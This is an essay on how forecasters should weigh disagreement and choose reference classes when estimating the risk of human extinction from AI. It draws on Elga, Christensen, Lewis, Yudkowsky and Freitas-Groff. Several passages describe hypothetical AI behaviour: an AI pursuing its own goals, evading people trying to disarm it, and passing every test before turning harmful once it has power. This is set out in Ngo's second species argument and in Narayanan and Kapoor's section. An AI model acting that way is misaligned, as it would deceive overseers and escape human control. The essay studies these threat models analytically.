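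Some people do react to superforecasters as they would to the $450 answer. One participant in the LessWrong thread looked through the superforecasters' published reviews of the case for AI risk and thought one answer seemed "obviously crazy". If a forecaster gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe, everyone could see the mistake, because extinction is a catastrophe. But a very low probability of extinction doesn't contradict anything both sides accept, and it looks absurd only to someone who already has a view about how dangerous AI is.

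### When the disagreement covers a whole field

The equal weight view seems to require you to suspend judgment about nearly everything, because you have thoughtful, well-informed friends who disagree with you on almost any controversial matter. Elga avoids this consequence by denying that most of these friends are your peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong on most of these questions. So when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, as Independence requires, she still expects Beth to get it wrong. Elga says that if Ann thinks Beth has been wrong consistently enough, Beth's disagreement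 should make Ann more confident.

Larsen could say the same about a superforecaster who disagrees with him about how fast AI will improve, whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own and whether companies can keep control of them. He could set aside his reasoning about extinction and still judge her less reliable because of her answers to those questions.

But Ann can repeat this move for every question on the list. Suppose she and Beth disagree about ten linked questions. Ann sets aside the first and uses the other nine to show that Beth is unreliable. Then she sets aside the second and uses the other nine, including the first. If she continues, she will dismiss Beth on all ten questions without ever giving Beth's opinion any weight. Beth can do the same to Ann, so each ends up judging the other's answers by her own, as in the horse race example.

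Elga considers an objection of this type, in which a critic proposes that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one question and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion of Beth. Similarly, you can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored the tabloids, but not if you ignored the fact that human beings have bodies, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they would also dispute whether that makes Beth a better judge of ethics. So the equal weight view doesn't settle what Ann should do about the cluster.

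This may mean Ann doesn't have to suspend judgment, but it doesn't entitle her to dismiss Beth. Once she sets the whole cluster aside, she has no independent grounds for claiming that Beth is probably wrong. Christensen doubts that she is left with no independent basis for assessing Beth, because she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks the pressure to revise one's view should fade gradually as a disagreement widens, and doesn't see how Elga can explain this if Ann either has an independent opinion of Beth or has none.

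Elga accepts that if Ann and Beth agreed about most of ethics and politics, and differed only on abortion and a few linked issues, Ann might well have to give Beth's view significant weight. Larsen and the superforecasters seem closer to this case. They agree about what counts as a good forecast and how to score one, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters and experts gave similar answers wherever the past data was clear. Larsen can reply, much as Elga does for Ann, that skill at geopolitical forecasting doesn't carry over to AI, so the agreed record is weak evidence on the disputed question. But he is better placed than Ann, because some AI forecasts resolve within a few years, which lets him check whether the skill carries over.

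Christensen describes a way to lower your trust in someone across a whole field without circular reasoning. In Seminar, the example behind his almanacs, a graduate student in meteorology becomes much less confident of an opinion when a stranger denies it. Then the stranger denies two dozen more of her opinions. As with the almanacs, so many disagreements suggest that one of the two is very unreliable. If she trusted herself more than him from the start, she should conclude that he is probably the unreliable one and return to most of her original opinions. She counts the number of disagreements against him without assuming that she is right about any of them.

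The rarity of hopeless meteorologists can't be her only reason for trusting herself more than the stranger, because it is an equally good reason to trust the stranger. Her opinions also have to be largely independent of one another. Suppose she holds ten unrelated opinions and is 80% confident of each. The chance that all ten are false is about one in ten million, so anyone who denies all ten has almost certainly made serious mistakes. If the ten are instead all true or all false depending on a single premise, of which she is 80% sure, the chance that they are all false is 20%, and someone who denies them all may simply reject the premise.

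Much of Larsen's disagreement with the superforecasters seems to depend on whether superintelligence is like a new species, so a long list of disagreements about AI may amount to only one or two. He also can't easily use both defenses for the same list, because Ann's dismissal of Beth relies on the disputed questions being connected, while the meteorologist needs hers to be separate.

### A missing reason to defer

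In his own answer to Birnbaum, Larsen claims less than any of this. He says only that one reason for deferring, good arguments, is missing. That limited claim is sound, because people can't defer to someone because of arguments that don't convince them, and Larsen can report that he wasn't convinced without first settling who is more reliable.

Larsen needs more than this to show that the superforecasters' disagreement is no evidence against him. Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. When the paper turns red, a chemist takes that as evidence of acid because the colour is a reliable sign of acidity. Likewise, if it rains on 80% of the days when a weather forecaster predicts rain, her prediction of rain tomorrow is evidence that it will rain. Litmus paper offers no arguments and the forecaster may offer bad ones, but the colour and the forecast are still evidence if they tend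 to be right. So even if Larsen is right that the superforecasters' arguments are weak, their low numbers may still be evidence against him.

He could try to close the gap by treating anyone who rejects a good argument as unreliable on the subject. Weatherson, who rejects the equal weight view, points out that if its defenders did this, their rule for responding to peers who have heard your reasons and still disagree would never apply. Such people have rejected reasoning that you accept, so they would no longer count as your peers.

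A superforecaster can also make Larsen's argument against him. She may agree that people who argue well deserve deference, and think that a good argument about an unprecedented danger starts from how similar fears turned out in the past. By that standard, Larsen's comparison of superintelligence to a new species looks weak, so the quality of his arguments gives her no reason to defer to him. If he may treat their disagreement as no evidence against his forecast, she may do the same for hers.

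Superforecasters judge the experts too. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the subject experts he dealt with. He was among the superforecasters more worried about AI, so he wasn't a sceptic dismissing the experts. But his judgment of what the experts knew was based on a limited number of conversations, as was Larsen's judgment of the superforecasters.

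The symmetry doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right. On Kelly's view, if one side has read the evidence about AI correctly, its opinion is better justified. But an outsider who knew only that each side found the other's arguments weak would have no reason to favour either. To judge between them, the outsider would have to study the arguments about AI or check how accurate each side's past forecasts were.

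## The reply that the right base rate matters more

Larsen's other answer to Birnbaum was that he and the superforecasters both start from past cases but disagree about which ones resemble advanced AI. This seems to avoid the circularity, because anyone can look up how often inventions or new species have caused extinctions, whatever they think of Larsen's arguments.

### Why a new species might be the better comparison

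Humanity has survived everything it has invented, including some things that people at the time had good reason to fear. Larsen can accept this record and still doubt that it is much evidence about superintelligence, because it is a record of tools. A nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody uses it, and it can't look for a way round the people trying to disarm it. An AI with its own goals that planned better than people do might be able to. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects possible reference classes for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI and similarly writes that killing every last human by accident would be hard, and that something that pursues goals is more likely to manage it.

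The closest historical precedent for such an AI may be the arrival of a more capable species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves.

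Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, turned the comparison into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) and called it the second species argument. It has four steps: people will build AIs far more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and such AIs would gain control of humanity's future, leaving humans as the second most powerful species on Earth.

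None of Ngo's steps is a count of past cases. The gorillas' fate supports the last step, because it shows that a difference in intelligence can become a difference in power. But it is not evidence about whether companies will build such AIs or fail to give them acceptable goals. So when Larsen treats "new species" as a base rate, he has already accepted something like Ngo's first three steps.

Gorillas are also endangered rather than extinct, so their history is better evidence that humans could lose control than that humans could die out. Freitas-Groff estimates the two outcomes separately. Across all his reference classes, the average probability of human extinction from AI by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how he averages. The average share of humanity's resources that AI would control is between 16% and 26%. Larsen's comparison would be more persuasive in a dispute about who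 will be in charge in 2100 than in one about extinction.

### What would a species base rate count?

To get a number out of the comparison, someone has to decide which arrivals to count and which species count as their victims. These are some of Freitas-Groff's estimates:

| Measure | Extinction rate |
|---|---|
| Large-animal species that died out soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same losses averaged over the eight living species of great ape | 6.25% |
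| The same losses averaged over about 450 species of primate | 0.11% |
| Added risk to a bird species for each mammal predator that people introduced | 0.58% |
| Added risk to a bird species for each mammal herbivore that people introduced | 0% |

The figures of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% are all based on the same extinctions. The 50% is the rate at which large animal species died out when humans arrived. To get 6.25%, Freitas-Groff treats humans as one of eight clever species, the other seven of which have, as far as he knows, driven no species extinct. With a broader definition of cleverness, he gets 0.11%. A forecaster who already thinks of superintelligence as like humans will choose 50%, and one who thinks of it as only slightly cleverer than what came before will choose something much lower.

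Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on why greater intelligence may not be enough to give one species power over another. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. If a species gains that power only once its intelligence passes some threshold, most arrivals of a more intelligent species will be harmless and a few will be disastrous, so the average outcome will not be typical of either kind.

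Many animals died out, but humans were the only invader. Humans reached Australia, the Americas and New Zealand at different times, and many large animals disappeared from each. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, kept far more of its own. Counting each landmass separately only gives us repeated observations of the same newcomer, and scientists still argue about how much of the loss in some places was due to climate. We can learn from these observations which animals humans endanger, but not how often a newly dominant species is like humans.

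Other human species look like the most relevant victims, because they resembled us most. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. The Denisovans of Asia and the small people of the Indonesian island of Flores also died out. If you count only these relatives, the extinction rate is 100%. But nobody knows how much of this modern humans caused, since Neanderthal populations were small and the climate was unstable. Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA, so they were partly absorbed into our population.

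Invasive species provide many more independent cases, but they resemble AI less. A rat that reaches an island can be dangerous without being cleverer than the birds there, because they have never met a rat. Freitas-Groff includes such species because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem. He considers the objection that animals die out through disease, predation and over-hunting, which may have little to do with AI. He replies that these are all ways in which a species uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same by other means. He also thinks his species estimates could be too high, because humans may get to design AI, or too low, because AI might keep improving itself.

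Technologies are no easier to count. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, and it would have been zero whatever the true risk, because otherwise nobody would be here to calculate it. Freitas-Groff starts from a neutral assumption under which the first threatening invention has a 50% chance of ending humanity, and lowers the figure with each one that doesn't. After n harmless inventions, the chance for the next is:

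P(extinction) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

The formula gives 5% if you group past threats into nine broad categories and 0.6% if you count about 80 separate inventions. The same history produces answers that differ by a factor of eight, depending on choices such as whether two kinds of weapon count as one threat or two. Freitas-Groff regards these figures as upper limits, because the formula ignores everything else we know, including how long humans have already survived.

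His averages for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives are surprising:

| Reference class | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |

A geometric average gives more influence to very small estimates, and the species class contains several. On that average, inventions look about five times as dangerous as new species. So Larsen could win the argument about which class AI belongs to and still not get a higher number, because the result depends so much on how the estimates are averaged.

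### AI as one more technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the species comparison. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They think it makes little sense to rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters instead. People today differ little in body and brain from their distant ancestors, but they have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare advanced AI with people who use AI, and they doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than those people.

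Defenders of the species comparison reply that prehistoric people hunted large animals with spears and fire, so a modest lead in technology was enough against species that couldn't copy it. They add that a person with AI's help can match a hostile AI only if the helping AI stays on the person's side, which is part of what the two camps disagree about.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to, because organisations hand over responsibility in stages. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it make important decisions. A more worrying AI would behave well in every test and turn harmful only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by using AI and examining the system's internals.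 People who make the species comparison doubt that this would work against something much cleverer than the developers. So whether AI is more like a tool or a species depends partly on how well people can detect deception, which you can't learn from the history of gorillas or electricity.

The history of technology does bear on how fast AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the gains from electrifying factories hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades too, however quickly the underlying methods improve. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

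Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that nobody can use past cases to calculate the probability of extinction from AI. They place forecasts on a spectrum according to how much past cases help. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which is good enough for business. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast. As an example, Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction from AI is much harder to forecast than that.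 People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's two essays are in some tension. In the later one they still say that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, yet they assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for familiar patterns to hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. The two claims are compatible if we can learn from history how technologies spread, because there are many examples, but not how often they cause extinction, because there are none. But then a superforecaster can't cite Narayanan and Kapoor in support of a low probability of extinction. If they are right, "technologies rarely cause extinction" is no better a basis for a probability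 than "new species often cause extinction".

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who forecasts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities complement other tools such as scenario planning. These are good reasons to write a number down even if the forecaster can't point to a convincing set of past cases, but they aren't reasons to think the number is right.

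### Putting a weight on each comparison

Forecasters don't have to pick one class and discard the other. The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose that if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies, it has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and if it turns out to be like a new and more capable species, the chance is 20%. Let w be the probability that it turns out to be like a new species, which includes the chance that anyone builds such an AI by then. The forecast is:

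P(extinction) = (1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 20%

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which corresponds to a w of about 1.4% on the rates above. The median AI expert put it at 3%, which corresponds to a w of about 15%. The forecasters didn't use this formula, so these values of w are only what their answers would imply if they had.

Someone with a w of 1.4% still takes Larsen's comparison into account. She thinks it unlikely that AI will be like a new species, but that possibility contributes 0.28 percentage points of her 0.38%, or nearly three quarters of the total.

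Now suppose she hears a new argument that AI systems will develop goals of their own. She judges that she would be five times as likely to come across an argument this good if AI were going to be like a new species as she would if it were going to be like earlier technologies. That 5 is the argument's likelihood ratio. Her odds were 1.4 to 98.6, so she multiplies the 1.4 by 5 and gets 7 to 98.6, which makes w about 6.6%. The table shows how her forecast would change with arguments of different strength:

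| Likelihood ratio of the argument | w afterwards | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bearing on the question) | 1.4% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 15% | 3% |
| 100 | 59% | 12% |

In this example, object-level arguments affect the forecast by changing the weight on each class, so they don't compete with base rates. That supports Larsen's claim that he wasn't rejecting base rates. One argument with a likelihood ratio of 12, or two independent arguments with ratios of about 3.5 each, would move the median superforecaster's forecast to the median expert's, which gives some idea of the size of the disagreement.

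The formula doesn't determine who should judge how strong the argument is. Larsen might put its likelihood ratio at 50. A superforecaster who has heard many clever arguments predicting disasters that never happened might put it at 1.5, which would raise her forecast only from 0.38% to about 0.6%. Each would be using their own view of AI to assess an argument about AI, which is what Birnbaum objected to.

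The two sides may not disagree about w. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 15% chance that AI will be like a new species. If one believes such a species would have a 20% chance of wiping us out and the other believes 2%, their forecasts come to about 3.1% and 0.39%, almost exactly the two medians. Arguing about whether AI is more like a species or a tool would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how likely such a species would be to wipe us out. Freitas-Groff's species estimates run from zero to 67%, so a disagreement of this kind is quite possible.

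### Who chooses the class?

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that the climate of Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen who live there but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, is deciding whether to go. Both statistics apply to him, but they support opposite choices, and neither shows how the climate affects Englishmen with consumption.

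AI is in John Smith's position if it is both a technology and an agent more capable than its makers. Its risk looks low if we go by the record of past technologies, and high if we go by humans' record with other large animals. No past technology has also been an agent more capable than its makers, so we have no record of how often such technologies cause extinction.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, a doctor would look for records of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. If there were only three such records, the doctor would have to decide whether they were enough or whether to use a larger, less similar group. With AI, the classes narrow enough to be convincing contain one case or none, and the classes with plenty of cases include things as unlike AI as bicycles and rats.

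Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies. Even if a forecaster's 3% is just her degree of belief, she can't claim it is reasonable without saying which facts about AI should guide it, and that again requires choosing a reference class. Hájek suggests taking conditional probabilities as basic. The probability of extinction given that AI is a technology and the probability given that it is a new species can then both be right, because they are conditional on different facts. But someone who has to act needs a probability given everything she knows about AI, which neither number gives her.

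People in online debates call the result "reference class tennis". One side proposes "new technologies" as the reference class, the other proposes "new species", and each thinks it has won. Looking at how similar disputes turned out can't settle how far to trust your own reasoning if you and your opponent disagree about which disputes are similar. Larsen's reply to Birnbaum has this weakness. His comparison with a new species rests on the view of AI that the superforecasters reject, so Independence still excludes it, even if he calls it a base rate.

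The superforecasters face the same problem. "Technologies rarely cause extinction" is less neutral than it sounds, because it is a useful base rate only if AI will behave like other technologies, and they have to rely on their own view of AI to say that it will.

Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not damning. Even with many possible classes, some will seem more plausible than others, and the spread of answers shows what range is reasonable. Comparing the classes also shows which one you have to rely on to reach a high or low number. His own range for extinction by 2070 is wide, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, but few of the classes support a probability above one half. Someone who is 90% sure of doom can't justify that from base rates alone and has to defend the additional arguments for it. Freitas-Groff admits that he weighted the classes partly by intuition, giving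 most weight to the species class, and he invites readers to try other weights in his spreadsheet.

Tournament results provide another answer to the objection. Forecasters of elections and wars always have many reference classes to choose from, as with Greece and the euro, yet some are still much more accurate than others. One participant in an online discussion of the outside view therefore argued that Tetlock's research counts against the tennis objection in general. If so, this would be a problem for Larsen, because if choosing the right base rate matters most, superforecasters have a proven record of doing that, at least in geopolitics, which would be a reason to defer to them.

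He can reply that the skill may not carry over, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't persuade them, because elections are too unlike alien landings. They point out that the person judging a forecaster's skill has a reference class problem too. That person has to decide whether forecasts about AI belong in the same class as forecasts about elections, and people who see AI as a normal technology will be more inclined to think they do.

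Tournament questions may also be easier. A critic in an early debate on LessWrong accepted that the outside view works well when you have a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. Kitchens on one street pass this test, and natural plagues roughly do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the historical record suggests about a 20% chance of a catastrophic natural plague by 2100. In the 2022 tournament the experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and both figures are sensible once you allow for better medicine. On AI, where the participants had no agreed record, the medians differed by a factor of eight. AI fails the critic's test under either comparison, because it differs from the steam engine far more than the steam engine differs from the electric motor, and from a prehistoric hunter more than one ape differs from another.

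Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen's colleague at the AI Futures Project, once urged people to use the outside view much more. He changed his mind, and in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he recommended that they stop using the term. He thought it had come to cover so many different things that it did more harm than good, and that people should say exactly what they are doing instead. His advice is useful here even though he is on Larsen's side of the wider dispute. Without the terms "outside view" and "base rate", the superforecasters' argument is that dozens of frightening inventions have not killed everyone. Larsen's is that AI may come to relate to us as we relate to other animals, many of which did badly. The superforecasters are counting cases, though in a class that may be the wrong one, while Larsen is drawing an analogy with one main case. An analogy can be a good reason to worry, but it shouldn't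 be given the authority that a frequency has in insurance.

So the reply leaves Larsen's reasoning circular, but it makes the disagreement easier to examine. "AI will be like a new species because it will have goals of its own, and testing won't reveal them" contains two claims that the superforecasters can dispute separately and that researchers can look for evidence on, whereas "Their arguments are bad" gives the superforecasters nothing to respond to. Such evidence would also be admissible under Independence, as long as both sides accepted it before knowing which of them it favoured.

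### How one superforecaster chose

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explained how he chooses among reference classes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute asked its panel of more than 330 experts on AI, economics and policy and 60 superforecasters what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. Mayland looked at how other technologies had spread. Their use usually grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. He judged that driverless cars were near the start of the fast phase and assumed their share would double every year. Starting from 0.27% at the end of 2024, he got 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%. Mayland suspected they had paid too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. He was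 treating AI as a normal technology, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Mayland took a different approach when the panel asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of these seven mathematical problems. At the time of his forecast, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. His interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prize. He estimated that their average age was about a century, which made progress look even slower.

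He also considered AI's results on mathematical tests. The hardest questions in a test called FrontierMath seemed closer to the prize problems than questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But when the interviewer asked whether such tests were a useful reference class, he said he didn't know, because the prize problems had demanded deep thought over very long periods. He reminded himself that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and tried not to let the problems' reputation influence him too much.

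The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rather than a reference class. In early 2025 Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, which later press reports suggested was the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, which he regards as a normal part of forecasting, since nobody can know everything. So a superforecaster facing a technical question about AI gave most weight to a domain expert, after assessing how far to trust him.

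Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among the panel's experts and 20.5% among its superforecasters. Mayland thought the others might not have seen Hassabis's statement, or might have given more weight to the prize's detailed rules. Those rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. This made success by 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. For the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the Clay Institute's announcement.

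The event in question then happened, much sooner than most people expected. In September 2026, as Metz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, with researchers passing ideas between teams of AI agents. If the press reports were correct, Hassabis had been right about the problem and off by only a few months, though a rival company solved it first. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians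 confirmed it the next day.

Forecasters had not expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said that forecasters were still predicting a proof in 2035 a week before the announcement.

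Mayland's question is still open, however, and the forecasters' scores will depend on how quickly the Clay Institute acts as well as on who understood AI. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The two-year wait prevents recognition before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 will score very well even though AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026. If the institute recognises a solution by 2030, the squared error on his 40% will be 0.36, against 0.63 for the panel's 20.5%. If it takes as long as it did with the Poincaré conjecture, his error will be 0.16 and the panel's 0.04.

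The episode still helps with the choice between classes. How long famous problems had stayed open was a fair guide until AI systems joined people in working on them. Larsen could argue that the safety record of past technologies will likewise stop being a good guide once a technology can act for itself. The episode supports him only a little, because it is one example from a field where computers can check every answer. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, since they allow that AI methods may improve suddenly and expect the dangers to depend on what people let AI systems do outside mathematics. Mayland, like them, expected progress there to be slow.

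## The case for giving other forecasters weight all the same

Someone who can't show that the superforecasters are unreliable still has to choose a number. Birnbaum proposed starting from the superforecasters' forecast and moving away from it as evidence against them builds up. The benchmark failures would shift some weight towards forecasters with better records, such as Larsen. But Birnbaum thought that greater accuracy on one hard set of questions didn't automatically justify moving far towards those forecasters' other beliefs.

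Birnbaum starts there because he thinks people overrate expertise in complicated subjects. Forecasting AI's effects takes knowledge of regulation, how technologies spread and AI itself, and nobody has a verified record in all three. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. Another participant in the thread replied that the value of expertise depends on the question. He said nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best chess move, and he couldn't tell where long-run AI forecasts fall between geopolitics and chess.

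Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning gives a 20% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and she combines this with the median superforecaster's 0.38%:

| Weight on the superforecasters | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 13% |

"Basically no update" means giving the superforecasters a weight close to zero. If the benchmark failures persuade her to cut their weight from 90% to 50%, her forecast rises a lot but is still at most half of what she would say on her own. How she averages the forecasts matters about as much as the weight she chooses.

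Birnbaum also criticised the common inference that if a question has no clear expert, one's own view should count for more. He thought this was probably true at the margin but "massively overrated in practice". If builders can't predict how long a kitchen will take because nobody knows what is behind the old units, the couple can't predict it either. They should be less sure of every estimate, including their own, and have no new reason to prefer theirs. Larsen would need to show that the difficulty of forecasting AI affects superforecasters more than it affects him.

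### Epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis, who researches catastrophic biological risks, argues for more deference than this in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He says you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, and less than an expert's.

In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about the tree except these two numbers, so he averages them and says 60%. If the tree is an oak, the squared errors are 0.04 for Adam and 0.36 for Beatrice, an average of 0.20, and Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't, Adam and Beatrice's errors average 0.40 and Oliver's is 0.36. Oliver beats their average by 0.04 either way, so over thousands of such trees he would do better than both. Lewis concludes that Adam should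 say 60% too. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so giving them extra weight would count them twice. Kelly would object that Adam, unlike Oliver, has seen the leaves, and that they may really support the view that the tree is an oak.

Lewis compares your opinion and an expert's to a sundial and an atomic clock. He describes students who take one economics class, learn an apparently decisive argument against the minimum wage, and discover that economists disagree about the policy. The economists all know the argument, so the most likely explanation is that they also know something the students don't.

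Anyone who wants to dismiss a group of experts has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Their poor record isn't enough unless yours is better, and their bias isn't enough if it could affect you just as much. Even if a bias affects only them, they may still be more reliable than you because they know more. And if you are better than one group, another group may be better than you. Larsen can point to his side's record on benchmarks, but he still faces this last problem. If he sets the superforecasters aside, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament are an obvious next group to consult, and their median of 3% is also well below the 10 to 30% that members of his team give.

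Lewis admits that to build an outside view from other people's opinions, you have to start with some idea of who is reliable and which experts are relevant to the question, though you can revise it later. He concedes that on hard questions, choosing whom to trust starts to resemble forming your own view of the subject. For example, whether AI researchers, general forecasters or historians of technology are the right experts on extinction from AI depends partly on what advanced AI will be like.

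### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, makes the opposite case. He argues that institutions often fail in ways that outsiders can see, because nobody inside them gains by fixing the problem. For example, he judged the Bank of Japan's policy badly wrong although he is not an economist. Lewis replies that Yudkowsky got that argument from a recognised authority. *Book review* (2017), a review of Yudkowsky's book, adds that people who claim to detect such failures should have decent evidence that they are better than average at it.

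Yudkowsky's main objection to modesty is that it ignores evidence. As he understands it, modest people put themselves in the class of everyone who thinks they reason well, and then assume they are as fallible as its average member. He applies the same rule to dreaming. If people are asleep for a third of the time they believe they are awake, then under this rule you should assign a 33% chance to being asleep now. But you can tell you are awake, even though a dreamer can't tell he is dreaming. Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they reply that they count only scientists' opinions, they have used their own judgment to decide whose opinions count.

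He does defer to particular people once he has evidence about them. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. He spent about two months helping to write a careful script, which failed. She had heard his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her.

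The dreaming example works because a waking person can notice ways in which being awake differs from dreaming. But a sound argument about AI and a subtly faulty one may feel the same to someone who believes them. Yudkowsky is right that people should use specific evidence about their own reliability, but it has to be evidence that a mistaken person would be less likely to have, such as good scores on resolved forecasts. He gives a similar warning in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, where he says that sloppy people who look for failures among experts will always find them, whether or not they exist.

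In a discussion below his essay, Lewis reduced the dispute to whether there are many subjects on which a careful outsider can beat the experts, and whether outsiders can tell which subjects these are. He thought only a track record could answer these questions. He rated the record of Yudkowsky's community as poor, with "one big win" on AI, the subject Larsen is arguing about. But a community that takes many unpopular positions will probably be right about some of them by luck, so one success is weak evidence that it can tell in advance where the experts are wrong.

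### Why pooling helps and when it fails

Pooling opinions can be worthwhile even if you think you are a better judge than most of the others. If each person's estimate is the truth plus a random error, and the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low. The typical error of the average is the typical individual error divided by the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten people's estimates reduces the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust argues that modesty is rationally permissible for people with limited abilities who work together, as jurors do.

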